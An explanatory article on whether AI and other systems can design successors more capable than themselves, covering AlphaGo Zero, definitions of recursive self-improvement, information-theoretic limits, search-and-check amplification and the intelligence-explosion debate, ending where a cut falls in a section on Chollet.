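# Evidence on systems designing successors more capable than themselves

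## What it means for a system to make something more capable than itself

A system improves on itself when it produces, or helps to produce, a system more capable than it is. In computing, the product may be a new set of numbers inside a neural network, a rewritten program or an entire AI model. Researchers have discussed the possibility since at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. They now have working examples to debate.

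In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, using only games against itself, starting from random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version.

### The parts of the process

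The designer is the system that produces or selects a new system, called the successor. Much of the research literature calls the designer an "improver". The checker is whatever scores a candidate, such as the rules of a game, a suite of software tests, a program that verifies proofs, or another model acting as judge. The search space is the set of candidates the designer can propose. A round is one pass in which a designer produces a successor, and in a repeated loop that successor takes part in the next round.

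With AlphaGo Zero, the designer is the current player together with the training procedure around it, the successor is the player after an update, and the checker is the rules of Go, which determine who won each finished game. The search space is limited to the numbers inside a network whose layout people had chosen. The program could not switch to another kind of network or invent another way of training.

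A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. The same network plays Go well with one set of weights and makes random moves with another. Training is the process of finding useful weights. It usually starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from a target, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

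The targets can come from people. Quanta Magazine (2017) describes how researchers gave earlier versions of AlphaGo 100,000 games by top amateurs to imitate, a method called supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answer. The system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, used a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. When the opponent is the system itself or an earlier version of it, the method is called self-play.

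A language model is a neural network that developers train on large collections of text to predict how a passage continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it only produces text. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "harness" for everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. An agent can read and edit its own harness because a harness is ordinary code and text, but changing the model's weights requires training.

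### Three different claims

The claim that a system has made something better than itself may mean that the successor beats its designer at the designer's own task, as stronger AlphaGo Zero players beat weaker ones at Go.

A successor may also do well at a task its designer never performed. For example, a program that designs image-recognition networks cannot recognize images itself, so it is no achievement for one of its networks to do better at that task. A more useful comparison is between that network and the best one people have designed by hand.

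The remaining possibility is that the successor is a better designer. Given the same starting material and resources, it would produce better successors than its own designer would.

A system can get better at tasks, old or new, without becoming a better designer. Suppose a bug-fixing program has two files, one containing its method for fixing bugs and the other its method for proposing changes to itself. The program rewrites the first file so that it reruns the tests after every attempt. The successor fixes more bugs than its designer did, and may also do well in a programming language the designer never handled. But the second file is unchanged, so given the same starting code, it will propose the same changes as before.

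In real systems, the ability to do tasks and the ability to improve systems are seldom neatly separated. A coding agent that edits its own code uses the same skills for both, so it is reasonable to hope that progress at one carries over to the other, but some of the early evidence is discouraging. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues, who built a self-modifying agent in 2025, identified a mismatch between an agent's benchmark scores and its potential for further self-improvement. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues report that their system AIDE² rewrote itself into a better research agent, but they could not establish that it had also become better at making improvements.

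Gains that grow from round to round do not prove that each designer is better than the last either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) show why with a toy case in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Suppose that, within a fixed budget, every improver has an expected gain of 0.1 when it starts from system A and 0.8 when it starts from system B. In a loop that moves from A to B, the later improver's expected gain will be 0.7 higher than the earlier one's, even though the two would do equally well from the same starting system. Gains can also shrink as a system nears the top of its scale, even while its designer is getting better. If a loop only tests each designer on its own starting system, running more rounds cannot separate the designer's skill from the ease of improving that system.

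A swap test can show whether a later system is better at designing successors than an earlier one. The experimenter gives both designers identical starting systems and budgets, then compares the successors they produce. Few studies run this test. In a census of 114 studies, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 that claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison and 4 reported a swap test.

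### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a sequence in which each system helps produce a successor that is better at producing the next one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a single round as an improver that takes a target and feedback and returns a changed target. Any loop repeats that step, but it is recursive only if the improver itself also improves.

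*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a better successor as one that achieves a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information. It also requires such gains to continue along the chain of successors. Sunehag measures each improvement relative to the system that made it, since a fixed target score gets easier to reach simply because each system starts nearer to it. Under this criterion, progress that comes only from reducing work must eventually end. If the starting system needs 1,000 steps to achieve an improvement of a given size, the work can fall at most 999 times, because each successor must save at least one step and no run can take fewer than one. A longer sequence must change the size of the improvement or the information that the designer receives.

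Others use the term differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet." *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved AI then helps more. That paper counts improvement through data as well as through code and designs, so it includes AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero's design stayed fixed.

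A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Anthropic's depends on who does the work. A fully automatic system would meet it even if each successor took ten times as much computing to find as the last, for a comparable gain, but that system would fail Sunehag's. A laboratory of people and models in which each generation took less computing to find than the last would meet Sunehag's definition but fail Anthropic's, because people would still be doing some of the work.

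Chen, Wang and Qu point out that what counts as an improvement always depends on some evaluator, and they divide the field by whether that evaluator stays fixed. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. These loops converge, and outsiders can evaluate them. In what they call open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, with no fixed external standard, and nothing in principle makes the process converge. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind. AlphaGo Zero is also bounded, because it could not change the rules of Go to make itself win.

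A loop can produce better designers while its scoring rules stay fixed, and fixed rules make the improvement verifiable. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that once a loop changes its own judge, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, and rising scores may reflect only a more lenient judge. Sunehag's criterion therefore uses the same outside evaluator for the whole chain. Showing that an open-ended loop has improved requires a measure that the loop cannot change.

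### What makes a comparison fair

Most systems do better when they have longer to work, so a comparison between designer and successor needs an equal computing budget. Equal time is not always enough, because the systems may run on different amounts of hardware. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues held, every program had five seconds per move, but AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's AI chips and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol ran on 48. AlphaGo Zero won with fewer chips, so the difference doesn't weaken the conclusion that it was the stronger program. If it had used more chips, its win would have been hard to interpret.

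Producing the successor also costs money, so the natural comparison is with the original system given the same amount to spend. The original might have done as well by making many attempts and keeping the best. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) includes the cost of finding and validating the new mechanism in the improvement budget, and Liu and colleagues ask researchers to report the cost of building a new improver separately from the cost of running it.

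Both systems must also do the same task under the same conditions. A hint counts as part of the conditions because it removes work that the other system had to do. When designers are compared, the conditions include the starting system, as in the swap test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that experimenters should freeze both designers before the final comparison and repeat the comparison over independent runs or groups of tasks. It also recommends reporting each designer's absolute gain alongside the difference between them. This is sensible because a new designer can beat an old one even when both make the system worse, if the new one does less damage.

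The test must be held out, meaning its material played no part in producing or choosing the system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what happens otherwise. Suppose a designer proposes 99 changes, none of which has any effect. The checker's score for each version is its true value plus an independent random error, and the loop keeps any change that scores above the current best. Counting the original system's score as the first, the i-th score is the highest so far with probability 1/i. The loop therefore accepts an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 changes, or about 4.2. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the final system will appear about 5 points better than the original. Its true gain is zero, which is what an unbiased test on fresh tasks will show on average. Real errors are rarely independent, so these figures are only a reference point, but choosing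 versions by noisy scores generally overstates the gain.

Testing on fresh tasks is a weaker safeguard when the judging model that guided the improvement loop also grades the final test. If that model scores long answers too highly, the loop will produce longer answers, and the final test will reward them again. The apparent gain exceeds the real one by the growth in that bias, multiplied by the degree to which the final grader shares it. Of the 90 studies in the census that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, 60% tested on tasks that had not been used to make any choice. Human coders, who were stricter, put the share at 45% in a random sample.

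A fair comparison must account for what people contributed. A designer that picks the best of ten candidates written by engineers has done less than one that wrote all ten. Chen, Wang and Qu grade human involvement by who validates a change. A person may review each change, audit the outcomes of an automatic signal, or be absent. Sunehag proposes that researchers define in advance what counts as inside the system, then tally human and machine work separately. Computing per improvement may rise while human effort per improvement falls. If human effort was what limited the project, improvements then arrive faster even though each one takes more computing.

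The table compares six cases against the three claims. Compilers, programs that translate source code into machine instructions, fall under two headings because making the next compiler is itself a compiling task. Self-play is marked "in part" because a stronger player supplies better games for the next round, but the procedure that learns from them stays the same.

| Case | Successor beats designer at the designer's own task | Successor does well at a task the designer never performed | Successor is a better designer |
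|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in board games | Yes | – | In part |
| Programs that search for neural network layouts | – | Yes | – |
| Compilers that compile themselves | Yes | – | Yes |
| Models whose output trains other models | Yes | – | – |
| Agents that rewrite their own code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems that help build new models at AI companies | Yes | – | Yes |

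## The view that a designer cannot exceed itself without outside information

Doubts that machines can improve on themselves predate working computers. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that its role was "making available what we are already acquainted with" (reproduced in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine*). On this view, a machine's output contains nothing that people did not put into it.

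A century later, the mathematician John von Neumann asked when a machine can build another as complicated as itself. Manufactured machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his answer, which is that there is a "critical size" of complication. Machines below this size make things simpler than themselves, but above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine making others of greater potential. Von Neumann never defined complication exactly, but he described it as "the potentiality to do things", which is closer to capability than to a count of parts.

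Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine consists of a constructor and a tape that holds a description. The constructor builds whatever the tape describes, so it can build something more complicated than itself. But a defender of Lovelace's view can ask where the longer description came from. If the machine wrote it unaided, the extra content must have come from the machine, and two theorems limit how much it can supply.

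### The data-processing inequality

In information theory, the mutual information I(W;X) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about W. If W is a fair coin flip and X is a report of the result, I(W;X) is 1 bit when the report is always correct and 0 when it is independent of the flip.

Now let W be the state of the world, X a trained model, and Y a second model trained only on text that X produces. The data-processing inequality states that

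I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

The proof adds up in two ways the information that X and Y jointly hold about W:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y).

I(W;Y|X), the information Y adds about W for someone who already has X, is zero because everything in Y that depends on the world came through X. I(W;X|Y) cannot be negative, so I(W;Y) cannot exceed I(W;X). For example, if X's training data ended in March and a football match took place in April, Y cannot learn the score from any amount of text produced by X.

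The inequality also limits performance, at least when time is unlimited. Anyone who has X could train Y from it and then follow Y's answers, so the best possible use of Y never beats the best possible use of X.

The conclusion follows only if all of Y's information about the world comes through X. A person who deletes X's false statements before training starts, or a laboratory test that determines which outputs to keep, is another source of information.

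Even without outside information, a successor Y can give better answers than its designer X usually gives. Suppose X answers each of many yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, with independent errors on each attempt. If Y learns the majority answer from 101 of X's attempts at each question, it will be right about 98% of the time. Y needs no new information to do this because X was already more likely to answer each question correctly than incorrectly.

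### The complexity of a program's output

Algorithmic information theory applies to single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million digits of π have low complexity because a short program prints them, while a million coin flips almost always need a program about as long as the list. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the counterpart of the data-processing inequality:

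K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

This is because one can join the shortest program for the input x and the shortest program for the procedure f with a fixed instruction to run the second on the output of the first. The combined program prints f(x), and c is the length of the instruction. A program's output is thus at most slightly more complex than the program and its input together.

The bound is severe for a closed improvement loop. Let x be the original system with its data, and f the procedure that runs the loop for 1,000 rounds. Describing f takes only about ten more bits than describing a single round, because the only addition is the number 1,000. Random choices seldom help, because computers usually generate random numbers with a short deterministic program.

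### A model that imitates itself

Neither theorem implies that a closed loop gets worse. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that it does when a model trains on its own output. In each round of his mathematical model, a share α of the training data is fresh material from the real world and the rest comes from the current model. The next model imitates the mixture. If P is the real distribution, Q₀ the original model and imitation is perfect, the model after t rounds is

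Qₜ = (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ)P + (1 − α)ᵗQ₀.

With 10% fresh data in every round, the original model's weight falls below a tenth after 22 rounds, and the sequence converges on the real distribution. With no fresh data, Qₜ = Q₀, which is a fixed point: each further round returns the same system.

The decline across successive models comes from finite samples. If a model produces a phrase once in 1,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing it. A successor that reproduces only what was in its sample will then never produce the phrase. Over many rounds, rare material disappears, which is called model collapse. Errors also accumulate over rounds. If each round adds an independent error of the same typical size to some average, the total error after 100 rounds is typically 10 times that size. If 10% of each round's data is fresh, the total error levels off at about 2.3 times that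 size.

Zenil's result assumes that the share of fresh data falls toward zero, which he treats as a requirement of autonomous self-improvement. That premise is doubtful, because a system could run its own experiments without human supervision and so receive fresh data in every round. In their survey of the field, Chen and colleagues list the minimum rate of outside signal needed to sustain improvement as an open problem.

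The argument also assumes that no reliable checker selects among the outputs. Zenil exempts systems whose standard of truth is "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment", such as a game engine. He argues that open-ended language and reasoning have no such perfect checker. A learned checker would be subject to the same collapse, and a model would learn to exploit a simple rule of thumb used as a checker. His theorems do not settle whether an imperfect checker can still support useful gains, which is an empirical question.

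### Rewriting the code does not change the class

Zenil's loop keeps the same training procedure throughout, but a system might instead rewrite its own code. A theorem in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* rules out one way that doing so could overcome the limit.

A yes-or-no problem is computable if some program answers every instance correctly and always stops. Suppose an agent with access to a resource A, such as a database, rewrites its solver, its checker and even the code that makes the rewrites. If a program with access to A can carry out each rewrite, a single fixed program with the same access can simulate all the rewrites and then run the final solver. Any problem the agent learns to solve was therefore computable with access to A from the start. This means the agent cannot rewrite itself into one that determines, for every program with access to A, whether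 the program eventually stops.

The theorem covers exact, deterministic answers, and A must include every outside resource the agent consults. Its main limitation here is that C(A) does not account for time or memory, so a program that finds a perfect chess move in a second belongs to the same class as one that needs longer than the age of the universe. The paper therefore does not claim that practical improvement has a limit.

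The theorem also doesn't show that a designer needs outside information to exceed itself. A programmer could write any finite collection of data into a program in advance, so adding the data leaves the class C(A) unchanged. Even a system that trained on every book ever written would stay inside C(A), so staying inside it doesn't imply stagnation.

### A program that solves tic-tac-toe

The two inequalities and the computability theorem all leave out the cost of computing. A small game shows how much that matters. In this position, X is to move:

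```
X | O | X
---------
O | O | X
---------
  |   |
```

The rules alone determine the value of each move. The bottom-right square completes the right-hand column and wins. The bottom-left square loses, because O then completes the middle column. The bottom-middle square blocks O, who must in turn block X at the bottom right, and the game is drawn. A program can apply the same reasoning to every position:

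```python
LINES = [(0,1,2),(3,4,5),(6,7,8),(0,3,6),
         (1,4,7),(2,5,8),(0,4,8),(2,4,6)]

def value(board, player):
    other = "O" if player == "X" else "X"
    if any(all(board[i] == other for i in line) for line in LINES):
        return -1
    if " " not in board:
        return 0
    return max(-value(board[:i] + player + board[i+1:], other)
               for i in range(9) if board[i] == " ")
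```

The function returns 1 if the player to move can force a win, 0 if best play leads to a draw, and −1 if the opponent can force a win. It first checks whether the opponent has just completed a line, then whether the board is full. Otherwise it tries every legal move, evaluates the resulting position from the opponent's side, reverses the sign and keeps the best result. From the empty board it returns 0 after examining 549,946 positions, of which only 5,478 are different.

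Suppose the designer is a program that contains these rules but picks its moves at random. It runs the function once on each position and stores the best moves in a table. The successor plays from the table and never loses, while the designer often does. The complexity bound still holds because a few hundred characters of code generate the table. The successor plays better because it has the results of a computation that the designer had not yet performed, not because it has information that the designer lacked.

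Go differs in scale, since its board has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, allowing at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². With a rule against repeating positions, every game ends and the rules determine perfect play. No computer could enumerate the possibilities, but a program that contains the rules has all the information it needs to play perfectly, so if it plays badly, the reason is too little computation.

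Turing (1950) gave this reply in general terms in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in discussing Lovelace's remark. He thought people denied that machines could surprise them because they assumed that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* objects that Lovelace wrote about originating something, while Turing answered a point about surprise. The objection is fair as a reading of Lovelace, but a successor can outperform its designer whether or not anyone credits it with originating the winning moves. Lovelace's phrase about making available what people are already acquainted with is also consistent with the tic-tac-toe table.

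### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues try to define information in a way that accounts for the computation required. They were partly responding to AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, using short rules and a short training algorithm, yet has a network with megabytes of weights. Classical measures imply that it learned almost nothing, a conclusion Finzi and colleagues reject.

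Their approach considers only programs that run within a time limit T. For data X, let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the data's "epiplexity", meaning the amount of structure that an observer with time T can learn. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer.

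They prove that computation can increase the entropy part, assuming that secure pseudorandom generators exist, as modern cryptography also does. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches k random bits into n bits that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from true randomness. For observers limited to reasonably fast programs, its output contains nearly n − k more bits of entropy than its input. These extra bits are noise with almost no learnable structure, so the theorem shows that the classical bound fails for observers with limited time, but not that they gain anything useful.

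The evidence about structure comes from experiments on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. The starting row and the rule determine the answer, and computing it takes 3,072 cell updates. Under rule 15, which gives simple periodic patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the output was effectively random to them. Under rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

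Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. A model that cannot carry out all 48 steps can learn how these patterns behave and use that knowledge as a shortcut. In a further test, some models could write out the intermediate rows. Past a certain computing budget, these models suddenly did better and the estimated structure fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule step by step and no longer needed the shortcut.

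Another experiment bears on whether a successor can acquire a skill its source never used. A short program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, and the researchers showed a model only part of the table. To predict well, the model had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, and it learned to do so. The program had no such skill, since it could look up the probabilities.

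These measurements depend on the networks and training methods the researchers chose, and the researchers stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee usefulness on any particular task. Still, the experiments show that a short program can produce data from which a model learns more than the program's own procedure.

### Where the view holds and where it fails

The view is correct about facts that the designer's information does not determine. *A Relative-Computability Theory* gives a small example. A teacher secretly chooses which of the last three binary digits of a number to count, possibly none. Given any number, the teacher answers 1 if an odd number of the chosen digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible choices, and each answer at best halves the number remaining, so no learner can be sure of identifying the choice with fewer than three answers. More computing power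 does not reduce the number of answers needed, even though a trivial program could apply any of the eight rules once it is known.

Suppose the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which in binary are 011, 101 and 110, and receives the answers 0, 1 and 1. The answer for 6 adds no information because it follows from the other two. The remaining choices are the last two digits together and the first digit alone. The learner cannot decide between them by thinking longer, but it can by asking one more question, about the number 1.

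The view is wrong when the designer can improve its successor by working out the consequences of information it already has. The best move in a board game, the proof of a theorem from given axioms and the output of a given program are all fixed before anyone works them out. A designer that works out such consequences can produce a successor that does things the designer could not, without any new facts about the world.

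A designer may be able to compute some facts about the physical world without observing them. Finzi and colleagues point out that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind natural data, simulated data could replace real data. The boiling point of a new compound, for example, may follow from known physics, in which case a designer with the right equations needs only enough computation to find it. But an isolated system cannot compute the result of last night's election, because nothing in its records determines it. Even when a calculation is possible, measuring is often easier. A designer trying to speed up a program could in principle work out the running time from the design of the chip, but it will usually run the program and time it.

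## The view that search and checking are enough and that gains can compound

Some researchers think a system needs little more than trial and selection, such as running a program and timing it, to surpass itself. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early theorist of control and feedback in machines, argued in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?", that a machine could do so. A machine given a list of good moves can play only those moves, he argued, but one that varies its play at random and keeps whatever leads to wins can find moves its designer never knew. This is possible because the designer only has to know how to recognize a win.

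Ashby called such a machine an intelligence amplifier. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, describes its two parts as a generator that proposes alternatives and a selector that picks among them better than chance, using a criterion from outside. The builder supplies that criterion and builds the machine, but need not know all the alternatives. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the criterion either brings in outside information or, like the rules of chess, has consequences that nobody has yet worked out.

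Natural selection shows that a process that cannot plan can produce something that plans. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce variants without foresight, and survival and reproduction select among them. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), this was enough to produce the human brain. The example leaves open whether the method is practical, since evolution had billions of years.

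### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as each side's pieces and freedom to move. It learned by changing the weights and swapping features in and out.

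Samuel's program had nothing better than its own weights to test them against, so he used look-ahead, which in effect let the same system check itself with more computing time. A crude score is more reliable when the program applies it several moves later, because some of a position's consequences have by then appeared on the board. The program therefore compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the immediate score closer to the look-ahead score.

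Samuel added a selection loop. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while a second copy, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. Alpha won 16 and lost 12 of the first 28 games. Samuel then required a majority of wins before Beta changed, so that Beta would not take on worse weights after one lucky win. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6.

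The games Samuel describes support a weaker claim than his main one. The program's play was "extremely poor" in the first seven games. By the last seven games of the first series, it was approaching that of "a better-than-average player", but the program still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel gives no results for games between himself and the program.

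Samuel also supplied the search space, a list of 38 features from which the program used 16 at a time, and he fixed the rule that having more pieces is good. If he had reversed that rule, the program would have become better at giving its pieces away. He knew of no satisfactory way for the program to invent new features, and he thought his tests had reached diminishing returns.

### Many tries and a checker

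Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers get longer.

A system that seldom succeeds can exploit this gap by trying often and keeping only what passes. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. The try fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

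1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one try in 100 succeeds, the chance that 200 tries all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the system has an 87% chance of at least one success. With 459 tries, that chance passes 99%. When success on each try is unlikely, the result depends almost entirely on the number of tries multiplied by the chance of success per try, so a system that succeeds once in 10,000 tries needs about 20,000 tries for roughly the same 87% chance.

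*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much repeated attempts help language models. One model fixed 15.9% of a set of reported bugs in real software with one try at each. With 250 tries it fixed 56%, according to the projects' own tests. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one try.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to an average success rate can be badly misleading. Brown and colleagues gave a small model, Gemma-2B, a set of competitive programming problems. It solved 0.02% of them with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had offered the same 0.02% chance, 10,000 tries would have solved about 86% of them. The actual figure was much lower because the model had almost no chance of solving most of the problems, and only a few were within its reach.

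*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the share of problems still unsolved after k tries per problem falls in proportion to k^(−α), commonly with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, 100 times as many tries cut the unsolved share only tenfold. The paper also proves that when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard, the best way to use a fixed number of independent tries is to give each unsolved problem one try and then move on. Each failure is evidence that a problem is hard, so the next try is better used on another one.

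### Making the rare success usual

Searching longer does not improve the system itself, so developers train a successor on the results that passed the check. If the system makes 200 tries at each of 1,000 problems and succeeds once in 100, it collects about 2,000 correct solutions covering about 866 of the problems. The successor learns to produce such solutions directly, without the search. Researchers call this distillation, or training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a slower search.

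Developers now train commercial language models in a similar way, through reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits the method with several recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics.

An invented example shows how the next round can start higher. Suppose every problem consists of steps of one kind, and the first system gets each step right one time in ten, so it solves a two-step problem once in 100 tries. Training on the solutions that passed the check raises its success at each step to nine in ten.

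| Steps in the problem | First system, one try | First system, 200 tries | Successor, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 87% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.0002% | 43% |

The first system would almost never have solved an eight-step problem. The successor solves many, and the next round can train on those solutions. This works only if the successor has learned the step. If it has only memorized the answers to the two-step problems, it is no more likely than the first system to solve longer ones.

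### What the calculation assumes

The chance of success must be high enough to produce a success in a practical number of tries. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, but that doesn't help if the first success would take a trillion tries. On the same programming problems, Brown and colleagues tested eight models from a family called Pythia, and none solved any of the problems in 10,000 tries, so there were no passing solutions to train on.

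The tries must also be roughly independent. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of misreading a question, and when it does, it makes the same mistake on every try and always fails. If it reads the question correctly, each try has a 2% chance of success. Its average success rate is still 1%, but its chance of at least one success in 200 tries is 49%, compared with 87% if the tries were independent.

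Finally, the checker must reliably reject wrong answers. Meir and colleagues describe a program meant to report whether any two numbers in a list lie within a given distance of each other. A model wrote a version that compares only neighboring numbers. It passed three tests but failed the fourth, in which another number separated the two close ones. Without the fourth test, the wrong program would have counted as a success. A checker's mistakes matter most when correct candidates are rare. If one candidate in 100 is correct and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the others, about half of those it accepts are wrong.

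### The claim that gains compound

Even if all these conditions hold, the successor need not be any better at producing further successors. I. J. Good made the stronger claim that it would be. He wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could "be put to work designing an even better machine", and he set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. If people had needed all their skill to build it, it could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

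The conclusion needs another premise, because an endless series of improvements can have a finite total. Suppose each gain makes possible a further gain k times as large. If k is 0.9, the total never exceeds ten times the first gain. If k is 1.1, the total after 50 rounds is more than 1,100 times the first gain and keeps growing faster. Yudkowsky treats the size of k as the central question. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the missing premise, that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This corresponds to a k of 1.

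Yudkowsky argues that k is probably well above 1, and his main evidence is human evolution. He reads the record as showing that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, though one might expect that if each improvement were much harder than the last. The intelligence of *Homo erectus* played no part in choosing the next mutations, whereas an AI could use each improvement at once in its search for the next. If capability rises in proportion to the total effort spent on improving it, steady outside effort produces linear growth, but effort supplied by the improving system itself produces exponential growth.

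Genewein and colleagues add that growth could in principle be faster than exponential if each doubling took less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. They expect growth to run into real limits long before it became infinite, though nobody knows at what point.

The evolutionary evidence is thin because it comes from a single lineage. Yudkowsky acknowledges that selection pressure for intelligence probably increased along the way, which could hide diminishing returns. He also accepts that evolving a better brain and engineering a better AI almost certainly differ in difficulty, and that reinvestment may achieve little below some threshold of ability, since mice would be poor at redesigning mice.

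The argument in Anthropic's 2026 essay does not require a machine that surpasses people at everything. One objection is that people still make the most important decisions, such as which problems to work on. Anthropic replies that big ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It says its model Claude now does this work well. Genewein and colleagues support the claim that most progress is incremental. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition fell about threefold a year over the last decade, and they attribute such improvements largely to many small changes.

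Anthropic, citing internal figures on its engineers' output, concludes that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well. That conclusion is too strong if people's share of the work stays fixed. Suppose people keep 5% of the work, at their old pace, while models do the rest ten times as fast. The work as a whole would then go about 7 times as fast, and only 20 times as fast even if the models worked instantly. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law, and reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. To get past the limit, models must take over more of what people still do, including choosing research directions. Anthropic thinks models may come to acquire this judgment, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

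Further evidence is therefore needed that a system that gets better at tasks also gets better at finding the next improvement, by enough to keep k at 1 or above. Higher scores on tasks with automatic checks cannot establish this. Salvaggio doubts that the second gain follows from the first. He describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could build and run the experiments, but they did not use feedback well or change course when an approach was plainly failing, and no test suite scored those choices.

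## The view that gains are real but each loop levels off

On another view, systems do improve on themselves, but every loop of improvement slows down because the easy gains come first and some part of the process fails to keep pace. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* quotes an early version of this view from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress gets harder as science comes closer to understanding intelligence. He called this the "complexity brake." The technology writer Ramez Naam defends the skeptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

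### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural network software Keras, made a broad case for this view in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is implausible. Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

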